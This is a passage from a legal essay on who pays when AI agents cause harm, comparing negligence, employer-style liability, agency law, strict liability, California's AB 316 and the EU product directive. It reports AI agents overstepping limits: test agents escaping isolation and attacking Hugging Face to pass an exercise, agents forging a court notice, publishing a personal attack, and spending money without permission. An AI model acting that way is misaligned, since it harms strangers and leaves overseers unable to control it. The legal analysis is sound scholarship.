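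The objection is correct about duty but not about much else. To prove breach, the claimant must identify something the defendant should have done, and if the only risk identified is that agents can cause harm, the only precaution is not to use them. Hand's formula rarely requires that, because giving up a useful agent also means giving up its benefits. The claimant therefore has to identify a narrower risk, such as confusion between people who share a name, and a precaution that would have reduced it. So courts could drop foreseeability from duty, as Arizona has, without making firms liable for everything their agents do.

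Hindsight is a more practical danger. After an accident, the chain of events looks obvious, and a jury may forget how many other things could have gone wrong. Abungu notes that courts try to consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Records of test results and earlier complaints help both sides by showing which warnings the firm did and did not have.

### When the only loss is money

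Abungu also limits the category to personal injury, which excludes most of the harm in the J. Lee example and in the incidents recorded in 2026, including the namesake's lost job and Hugging Face's repair costs.

Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely financial losses, and cites the Restatement for the rule that there is no general duty to avoid causing them. But deployers have a general duty of reasonable care when they create a risk of physical harm to others. Otherwise, Herbosch says, the duty depends on the deployer's relationship with the victim. A doctor has such a relationship with a patient, but the debt-collection firm had never heard of the namesake.

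This is a bigger obstacle for the namesake than foreseeability. The firm could fail Hand's test badly, by refusing to spend $10,000 to save strangers $54,000, and still owe those strangers nothing in negligence if they lost only money. They would need another claim, such as defamation or a violation of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, if that statute covered the firm. A claim for psychological injury might also avoid the problem, though courts limit those claims too.

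### California's case against OpenAI

A state can sue over dangerous conduct without having been injured itself. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

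*People v. OpenAI* rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance rather than on negligence, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Public nuisance is a claim against conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. The state wants the court to stop the practices, order the return of money that people and organisations lost, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. The state also says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and it could win on that point even if the attack was unforeseeable.

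Foreseeability still matters to the accusation that OpenAI's testing was unsafe. The complaint describes OpenAI's models as ones that "do not behave predictably". This is compatible with the claim that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI could know that its models sometimes took destructive steps without knowing which company they would attack. On this view, unpredictability is a reason for stronger precautions, which is the opposite of Bathaee's conclusion.

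The state's evidence varies in strength. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, which would suggest recklessness if OpenAI ignored the signs but negligence at most if it missed them. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable if many of them happened before July, but much weaker evidence if most happened later.

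The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), also objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This objection fits Hand's formula well, because one company can probably secure its own tests much more cheaply than everyone with an internet connection can prepare for an attack.

In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, OpenAI said it had investigated the incident openly, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a reasonable lab would have planned for a problem that every major lab knew about.

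The suit followed a formal investigation in which the state subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. By early December, no ruling had been reported.

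Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, filed on 1 June 2026, by contrast includes a claim of common-law negligence, along with strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But that case is about ChatGPT's dangers to the people who use it. A negligence ruling might clarify what an AI developer owes its users, but it would be less help in deciding what a deployer owes a stranger its agent targeted by mistake.

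## The third view: a deployer answers for an agent as an employer does

The third view is that whoever puts an AI agent to work should answer for it as an employer answers for an employee. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the employer has to pay, however well it chose and trained the driver. This rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), is the most familiar kind of vicarious liability. It is harsher than negligence, under which a firm that paid for a second identity check in the example of the 20,000 accounts would owe nothing to the roughly four people it still harmed.

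The main argument for the rule is fairness. A firm keeps the profit when delegated work goes well, and some accidents are a regular part of that work. If the strangers harmed in those accidents have to bear the losses, they are subsidising the firm. An employer can also usually pay compensation, while the employee often can't. That matters even more with AI agents, which own nothing and can't be sued.

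Judge Henry Friendly gave the fairness argument its best-known form in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when a seaman came back drunk from shore leave and turned some wheels on the drydock wall, flooding the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. The seaman was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, and nobody could have predicted exactly what he did. The government still had to pay, because sailors sometimes come back drunk, and some damage around the ship is a characteristic risk of keeping a crew.

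Friendly doubted the economic argument that making employers pay prevents accidents. He pointed out that dock owners might put locks on their valves if they bore such losses, and that a shipowner could do much less. The argument fits AI agents better than sailors, because J. Lee's namesake can do nothing to prevent the harm, while a deployer can remove a tool, limit whom the agent may contact or require approval before a message goes out.

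An employer is vicariously liable only for an employee's torts, not for every harm the employee causes. The four people would therefore have to show that a human clerk who made the same mistake would have committed a tort. The court would look at that one decision, rather than at whether the firm's whole system was careful enough, as it would in negligence. It would consider whether the file contained a date of birth that didn't match and whether a careful clerk would have noticed. A namesake whose details matched J. Lee's in every field might still get nothing.

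The rule greatly helps people who lose only money. An employer is liable for whatever tort the employee committed, including defamation and deceit, which cover financial loss. If a clerk falsely told the namesake's boss that the namesake had defaulted on a debt, the namesake could sue the firm for the clerk's defamation without proving that the firm owed strangers a duty of care. For the namesake to bring the same claim over an AI agent's message, the court would have to treat the message as though a clerk had written it.

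### What the agent had authority to do

An agent's actual authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, including steps the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency with an assistant who must get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how, and the assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant had authority to do this because a reasonable person could have believed that the boss wanted it. The paper also cites a 1999 case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

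Under section 7.04, a principal is liable for harm the agent does with actual authority if the agent's conduct is a tort, or would have been one had the principal done it. The second alternative suits AI agents well because it applies even if the agent cannot commit a tort. If the firm tells its agent to inform every debtor's employer about the debt, a court can treat the messages as the firm's own.

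Forgery is outside the agent's authority in variant 3, because no reasonable assistant would take "recover $4,000" to mean that the firm wanted a fake court notice. It is harder to say whether ten phone calls a day to J. Lee are within that authority, and the answer may depend on what the firm had tolerated before. A manager who sees the call records every week and never objects gives an assistant good reason to think the calls are welcome.

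Authority also has to come from the principal. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent that had stopped for lack of instructions resumed when another agent posted "GO". An employee can't get authority from a colleague who has none, so OpenAI did not authorise the attack in this sense.

### Forbidden methods and private errands

Employers answer for much more than they authorise. Under section 7.07 of the same Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct that the employer controls. They act outside that scope when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

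The classic case of a forbidden method is *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862). A driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned the rival's bus. The company had given its drivers a printed card forbidding them to race or obstruct other buses. It was still liable, because the driver was doing his job of winning passengers for the company. One of the judges, Willes, observed that otherwise an employer could avoid liability by giving employees secret instructions.

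Variant 3 is very similar. The agent was collecting a debt from the firm's debtor, and the notice was a way of getting the money. Under *Limpus*, the firm could not protect itself by adding "never impersonate a court" to the agent's instructions. It would not matter whether the agent disregarded that line or lost it when the software summarised an earlier conversation. In negligence, the same line would be evidence that the firm had been careful, so the second and third views differ most on this point.

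Employers have had to pay for fraud as well as for deliberate acts like the driver's manoeuvre, though a court might hesitate over forgery because it is a crime and seems much worse than blocking a bus. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a client into signing her property over to him, and the House of Lords held the firm liable although only the clerk stood to gain. The forger in variant 3, by contrast, was working for the firm's benefit.

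OpenAI would be liable, as the bus company was. It had warned its agents that any approach except exploiting the specified flaw would fail the exercise, but they attacked Hugging Face to pass it. A break-in is also a fairly characteristic accident of reducing agents' safeguards and testing how well they can hack.

An employer's liability has limits. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked a man down in London and broke his leg. The cart's owner argued that the cart had no reason to be in that part of town and that his servants might have gone there to see a friend. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that a master is still liable if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is "going on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the injured man £30.

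The UK Supreme Court considered a modern frolic in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. When his job required him to pass payroll data to outside auditors, he kept a copy, and he later published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity, but he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer, and the court treated that motive as highly relevant. Friendly had similarly reasoned in *Bushey* that the government would not have had to pay if the seaman had recognised the dock's guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

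### Employees, contractors and Yao's four questions

All these cases concern employees. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's torts. Section 7.07 defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A homeowner who hires a roofing company pays for a finished roof and normally isn't liable if a roofer drops a hammer on a passer-by.

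Yao thinks that many users of AI agents are in the homeowner's position. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which people act together when each intends the joint activity, their plans fit together, they respond to each other, they stay committed, and all of them know this. Yao claims only that agents imitate these conditions well enough for users to relax their supervision, not that software can meet them. Harm follows when the user and the agent turn out not to have shared a plan.

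Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaboration, either the agent works out how to reach the human's goal or the human acts on the agent's advice. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did the latter when they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent departs from any plan the user could reasonably have endorsed. A court would classify the particular harmful step, rather than the whole incident, by looking in the agent's log for the answers to four questions:

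1. Did a human give the agent an overall objective?
2. Can the court follow a chain of means and ends from that objective to the harmful step, through the subgoals the agent stated or the tools it used?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something irreversible, legally consequential, outside the user's usual environment or likely to affect a third party?

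If the chain exists but nobody authorised the means, Yao applies the contractor rules. If there is no chain, or the agent has adopted a new final aim, the case is a frolic. The answer to the fourth question determines only whether the agent should have asked first.

The Davos sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised end. In Yao's view, asking for a speaking slot or meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, so the user's liability depends on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the means. The developer, the tool's provider or the deployer may be liable if the agent could commit money without a spending cap or an approval step. The user would be partly to blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket power to make contracts.

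The Scott Shambaugh case began as ordinary delegation, moved toward drift when the agent wrote a personal attack, and became a question of unauthorised means when the agent published it without review. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs, and thinks a developer or deployer may be primarily liable. Yao's approach doesn't settle much here, because the operator was also the deployer.

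For the debt-collection firm, the choice of analogy matters a great deal.

| What the agent does | If it resembles an employee | If it resembles a contractor | On Yao's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the wrong J. Lee's employer about the debt (variant 1) | Firm liable if a clerk's mistake would be a tort | Firm liable only for its own fault | Contractor rules, but the firm may be liable as a deployer that required no approval |
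| Forges a court notice (variant 3) | Firm liable, as in *Limpus* | Firm probably not liable for the method, with some exceptions | The same as for variant 1 |
| Sets out to ruin J. Lee after an insult | Firm probably liable under *Bushey*, less clearly under *WM Morrison* | Firm liable only for its own fault | A frolic: the firm is not liable as a user, and the developer is strictly liable |

### Whether leaving the means to the agent should excuse the user

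The contractor analogy gives too much weight to whether the user gave detailed instructions. The bus driver chose his own manoeuvres too, and he was still treated as an employee. The legal test includes the *right* to control the work, and a user who types one line normally keeps that right. The user can add a rule, demand to see each message or stop the agent. Desai and Riedl quote a comment in the Restatement that a principal's right of control presupposes the capacity to give instructions and end the relationship at any time.

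Most of the reasons for excusing a contractor's client also don't apply to the user of an AI agent. A roofing company has its own business, can insure itself and can include the cost of accidents in its prices, and a passer-by it injures can sue it. None of this is true of an AI agent, so if the user is excused, the victim has to find someone else to sue.

Yao answers that the developer or deployer takes the contractor's place. This is reasonable for someone like the Davos user, who asked a finished product to arrange some meetings. He resembles a homeowner whose contractor is the company that supplied the agent, not the agent itself. The debt-collection firm is in a different position because it gave the agent its customer records, chose its tools and wrote its instructions. Even under Yao's framework, the firm is a deployer as well as a user, and being a user should not release it from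 what it owes as a deployer.

If control over the means creates liability, firms also have an incentive to control their agents less. A firm that writes ten pages of rules for its agent would be more exposed to liability than one that writes "get the money". Yao reduces this problem by counting a knowing grant of blanket authority against the user, but a firm could still face less liability by staying ignorant than by supervising.

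Classifying the agent as a contractor wouldn't fully protect the firm. Under section 7.05, a principal is liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. This rule applies the second view to delegation, and it covers contractors as well as employees. Shambaugh's operator would have to justify leaving the agent running for six days after the post. Section 7.08 goes further for torts committed in dealings with other people, such as misrepresentation. A principal can be liable for these if the agent appeared to have authority to act for it, even if the agent was not an employee. The forged notice might fall under this rule, because J. Lee could reasonably believe that the agent was entitled to demand the firm's money.

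### Drift as a frolic without a private life

Yao calls autonomous drift a "computational frolic". When it happens, the user is no longer vicariously liable, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design because it built a system that could abandon the shared plan without checking with anyone.

However, a frolic excuses an employer because employees have private lives. The cart driver might have had a friend to visit, and Skelton had a grudge. Their employers gained nothing from these pursuits, and the people harmed could sue the employees personally. Software has no private life. The collection agent turns on J. Lee after an insult while collecting a debt, using the firm's records and email account. By Friendly's reasoning, the episode looks like a characteristic accident of sending agents to demand money from angry people.

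A deployer's best reply is *WM Morrison*. Skelton's grudge also began at work, and he also used data his employer had given him. But he was trying to hurt his employer, and he went to prison for it. The collection agent is not trying to hurt the firm, and no court can punish the agent, so exempting the firm would leave J. Lee with a claim against the developer at best.

Yao's central example of drift makes the frolic rule look better than it is. The example draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, a company that offers AI companions, and concerns a chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. Because the user is the victim, it would be absurd to hold the user responsible, and the rule does no harm by ending the user's liability. In the J. Lee example, the user is a business and the victim is a stranger, so the same rule shifts the loss away from the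 business, which was making money from the work.

A firm in California might not be able to use the frolic argument, because it comes close to pleading that the system acted autonomously, which AB 316 bars as a standalone defence. The statute still lets defendants argue that others share responsibility, as the Independent Tribune notes, so the firm could try to pass some of the loss to the developer.

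The frolic rule would also make cases depend heavily on the agent's log. The messages to J. Lee may be identical whether the agent is after the money or revenge, and the party J. Lee is most likely to sue often controls the log that would show the agent's motive. Yao recognises this conflict of interest and would let courts draw conclusions against a party whose logs are missing or incomplete. Yao concedes that nobody has yet tested the framework against actual rulings.

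### Whether software can be an agent in law

Desai and Riedl object to the whole comparison. Legal agency depends on the agent's consent, and software can't consent. Agency law also relies on threats to control human agents, who may have to perform the contract themselves, lose their pay or face punitive damages if they exceed their authority. Software doesn't respond to such threats as a person would, and Desai and Riedl warn against treating the negative scores that models receive in training as a kind of pain. They also fear that describing software as a real agent could lead to legal personhood for it, which its owners could use as a shield against liability.

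The duty of loyalty raises a similar difficulty. Human agents must put the principal's interests ahead of their own, and it is hard to see what this could mean for something that has no interests to set aside. Desai and Riedl observe that the standard theory of agents in computer science has no equivalent of this duty, and they want developers to use the duty as a guide when training models.

These are good reasons not to call an AI agent a legal agent, but they have less force against the third view. J. Lee's claim would rest on the firm's control of the work and its profit from it, not on any promise between the firm and its software. Penalties can't influence the agent, but that matters little because employer liability is meant to influence the employer. The more serious problem is that section 7.07 requires a tort *by the employee*. A court would have to get round this by imagining a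 human clerk in the agent's place, or by relying on the wording of section 7.04, which covers only authorised acts.

Kolt's earlier position withstands most of these objections. Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what tends to go wrong: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not pursue the principal's interests. Kolt accepts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with systems that work very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, but argues that agency law can still supply principles for designing and regulating these systems, whether or not they are legally agents.

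Desai and Riedl recommend something quite close to this, since they too would learn from agency law "only by analogy". They complain that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects third parties. But they discuss third parties mainly as people who contract with an agent and need to know who is responsible for it, whereas the namesake in variant 1 never made a contract with anyone.

They disagree more sharply about remedies. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure, while Desai and Riedl put more trust in the systems that already support online shopping. They argue that an agent can't buy blueberries unless the shop cooperates, and that the shop can set limits through its API, the interface other programs use to make requests. This offers some protection in shopping but very little in debt collection, because an agent can email a forged notice without anyone's cooperation.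 Even for shopping, the argument proved too optimistic, since Perplexity's agent was making purchases on Amazon's website over Amazon's objections.

### Agency ideas in court

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this. The argument reversed the usual rule of agency law, that principals are responsible for what their representatives tell customers. Laura Mack, whose landlord disowned its agent's promise about her rent, has a similar complaint, but a small-claims ruling from British Columbia would not bind a court in North Carolina.

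*Mobley v. Workday* is more important, but the "agent" in that case is a company. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He accuses Workday of discrimination by age, race and disability. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and the federal court in San Francisco has let him sue Workday on that basis. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court has limited the theory to what Workday's own AI does and excluded screening by criteria that an employer chose.

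The distinction would work well for a collection firm that hired an outside company to run its agent. If the outside company's model came up with the forged notice, J. Lee would have a claim against that company, and perhaps against the firm as its principal. If the firm had set a rule to contact every debtor's employer, the firm would have to answer for that rule. Where the agent fills in the details of a vague setting, the firm's instructions are much harder to separate from the model's output.

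Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, and in June 2026 it ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday is now trying to break up the collective, which has about 15,000 members, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). It also opposes the applicants' request to run a full class action. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

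In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the court had to decide who acts when an AI agent acts. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access them after Amazon told it to stop (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

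The statute applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The appeal judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

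The judges added that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, "including tort claims", so the ruling is not binding on J. Lee's argument. But its reasoning weighs against Yao's, because the court treated the visit to Amazon as the users' own even though they left the clicking to Comet's assistant. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider that did more to help its users might, at some undefined point, become the legally relevant actor. He also wonders what the ruling means for users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead.

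On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, arguing that its customers had agreed to terms that forbid unauthorised agents.

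If a court did extend the "tool" reasoning to tort, the firm in variant 3 could no longer argue that its agent was a contractor or had gone on a frolic, because a tool can do neither. But there would also be no employee whose tort the firm had to answer for. The forged notice would count as the firm's own act, and J. Lee would again have to prove that someone there meant to deceive or was careless, unless the firm were strictly liable.

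## The fourth view: liability without fault, and how to divide it

Under strict liability, J. Lee would only have to show that the firm's agent sent the forged notice and that the notice caused a loss. This seems harsh on a firm that took every sensible precaution. But someone has to bear the loss, and the namesake in variant 1 never chose to deal with the agent and gained nothing from its work.

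Victims also struggle to prove fault, because most of the evidence is in the developer's training records and the deployer's logs. Sometimes there may be no fault to find. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against this. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) goes further and argues that human and machine contributions are often too entangled for a court to trace what caused a harm. It would replace that inquiry with strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors. The claim about entanglement seems exaggerated in J. Lee's case, since a log may show exactly which search led to the wrong person. It is more persuasive for the attack on Hugging Face, because so many agents contributed.

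Strict liability can also discourage firms from using agents too much, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 about risky activities in general. In the example of the 20,000 accounts, a firm that pays for a second identity check still harms about four people, who lose $6,000 in total. Suppose that the agent, even with the check, saves the firm $4,000 over posting standard letters, which harm nobody. Under negligence, the firm owes the four people nothing, so it uses the agent even though they lose more than it saves. Under strict liability, it would have to pay them the $6,000, so it would post the letters instead.

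### Dangerous activities and escaped animals

English law has imposed liability without fault for some dangerous activities since *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits the rule to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

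Debt collection by an AI agent would probably fail this test, because its usual harms are not physical. Testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards comes closer, since few companies do it. But a court would have to decide whether damage to computer systems is physical harm. OpenAI's estimate that its improved monitoring would have given an early warning also suggests that reasonable care might have been enough.

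Foreseeability also limits what these defendants pay for. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery's solvent seeped into a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable under *Rylands*, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm in Washington State into killing their young. The blasting company did not have to pay, because the risk of frightening mink is not why the law treats blasting as dangerous.

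Liability for animals depends on the kind of animal. Someone who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. For domestic animals, Mukherjee and Chang cite section 509 of the Restatement (Second), under which keepers are strictly liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal is abnormally dangerous. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu compared machines to animals in *Robots as Animals* (2009).

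If courts treated AI agents like dogs, strict liability would depend on earlier warnings. OpenAI would probably be liable, because its staff had seen agents escape their isolation weeks before the attack. A firm whose agent had never forged anything would not be strictly liable for variant 3, even though J. Lee would find carelessness hardest to prove for a first forgery. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a similar limit for criminal law, under which users would be strictly liable only for risks that are common knowledge.

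A better comparison for agents that break out of confinement is the old rule on straying cattle, under which the owner pays for damage to a neighbour's land even if the fence was sound. Applied to AI, the rule would make whoever was confining an agent pay for what it does outside. It would suit the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to confine its agents, and the court would only have to decide whether they got out and did damage. But it would not help J. Lee, because the collection agent never escaped; the firm gave it an email account and told it to write to people.

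### Defective products

American product liability is strictest about manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle. Copies of a program are identical, so most claims about AI agents would concern design or warnings. Under the Restatement's product rules, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the *foreseeable* risks of harm, which is close to asking whether the developer was negligent. California has made this easier for claimants since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

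An agent may not count as a product. Haykel reports that American courts usually treat standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside these rules, though this may be starting to change. Claims over self-driving technology also failed for years, until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for an Autopilot crash.

Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss either, and the rules on animals and dangerous activities mostly require physical harm. So the view that is most generous to victims in principle does little for the namesake who lost a job. In the United States, the closest thing to strict liability for variant 1 is still the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, if it covers the firm.

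### Punitive damages for uninsurable disasters

None of these rules can properly deter a disaster too large for the company to pay for or any insurer to cover. A developer that would be bankrupt after $50 billion of damage has no financial reason to care whether the total is $50 billion or $5 trillion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. When such a system causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, Weil would add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer had taken.

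For example, if an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million. If it also has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident that reveals the danger, a court would have to award $100 million in punitive damages after such an accident for the developer to face an expected cost of $10 million in advance. The developer would then have a reason to spend up to $10 million on removing the risk.

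Nobody knows these probabilities, so a jury would have to estimate them after hearing rival experts. This makes foreseeability harder to judge, because the court has to put a dollar value on a disaster that hasn't happened. American courts also usually require malice, recklessness or something similar before they award punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the small accident did $2 million of damage, Weil's award would be fifty times that. The attack on Hugging Face would be a natural test case, since it did limited damage but, unlike a misdirected debt letter, gave reason to think that similar agents could do far more.

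### What California's AB 316 changes

AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts describes this prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

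The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) notes that plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims, so the bill does not impose strict liability. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy argument, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system worked. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence.

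The exception for foreseeability leaves defendants a good deal of room to contest liability. In variant 3, the firm can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent forged the notice on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen a forgery. It would probably rely on much the same evidence about how the agent chose its steps.

### What the European directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), goes further. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a manufacturer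 can't fix this by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works.

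Foreseeability still matters, though. When judging a product's safety, courts consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, but not by proving only that it didn't know about the defect itself. This defence could protect the developer of the first agent to misbehave in a completely new way, but probably not the developer of the second. Countries can remove the defence for certain products.

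The directive's most important limits are on the kinds of loss it covers. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the victim uses it exclusively for work, and loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to support a claim. If the agent's message made the namesake in variant 1 seriously depressed, the namesake could claim for the illness and for income lost because of it, but apparently not for income lost because the employer dismissed them.

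Companies can't claim, which would exclude Hugging Face even if the attack had happened in Europe under the new rules. A developer in OpenAI's position could also argue that it had only been testing its agents and never put them on the market. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

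A deployer's liability depends heavily on who built the agent. A firm that merely uses someone else's agent is not a manufacturer. It becomes one if it develops an agent for its own use, puts its own name on one, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. It is unclear whether connecting a general-purpose agent to customer records and telling it to collect debts counts as substantial modification. The firm has a good argument that it doesn't if the developer considered such uses in its first risk assessment.

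According to the European Parliament, the new directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, but an AI system counts as new if an update or its own learning substantially changes it. Countries also have to pass their own laws, and some have been late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. EU directives don't normally bind private companies until a country has passed its own law, so Austrian victims may have to wait to rely on the new rules.

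In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault and causation in ordinary negligence claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

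### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Strict liability means the victim shouldn't bear the loss, but it doesn't determine which of the other parties should. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI agents, each party can take different precautions.

| Case | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
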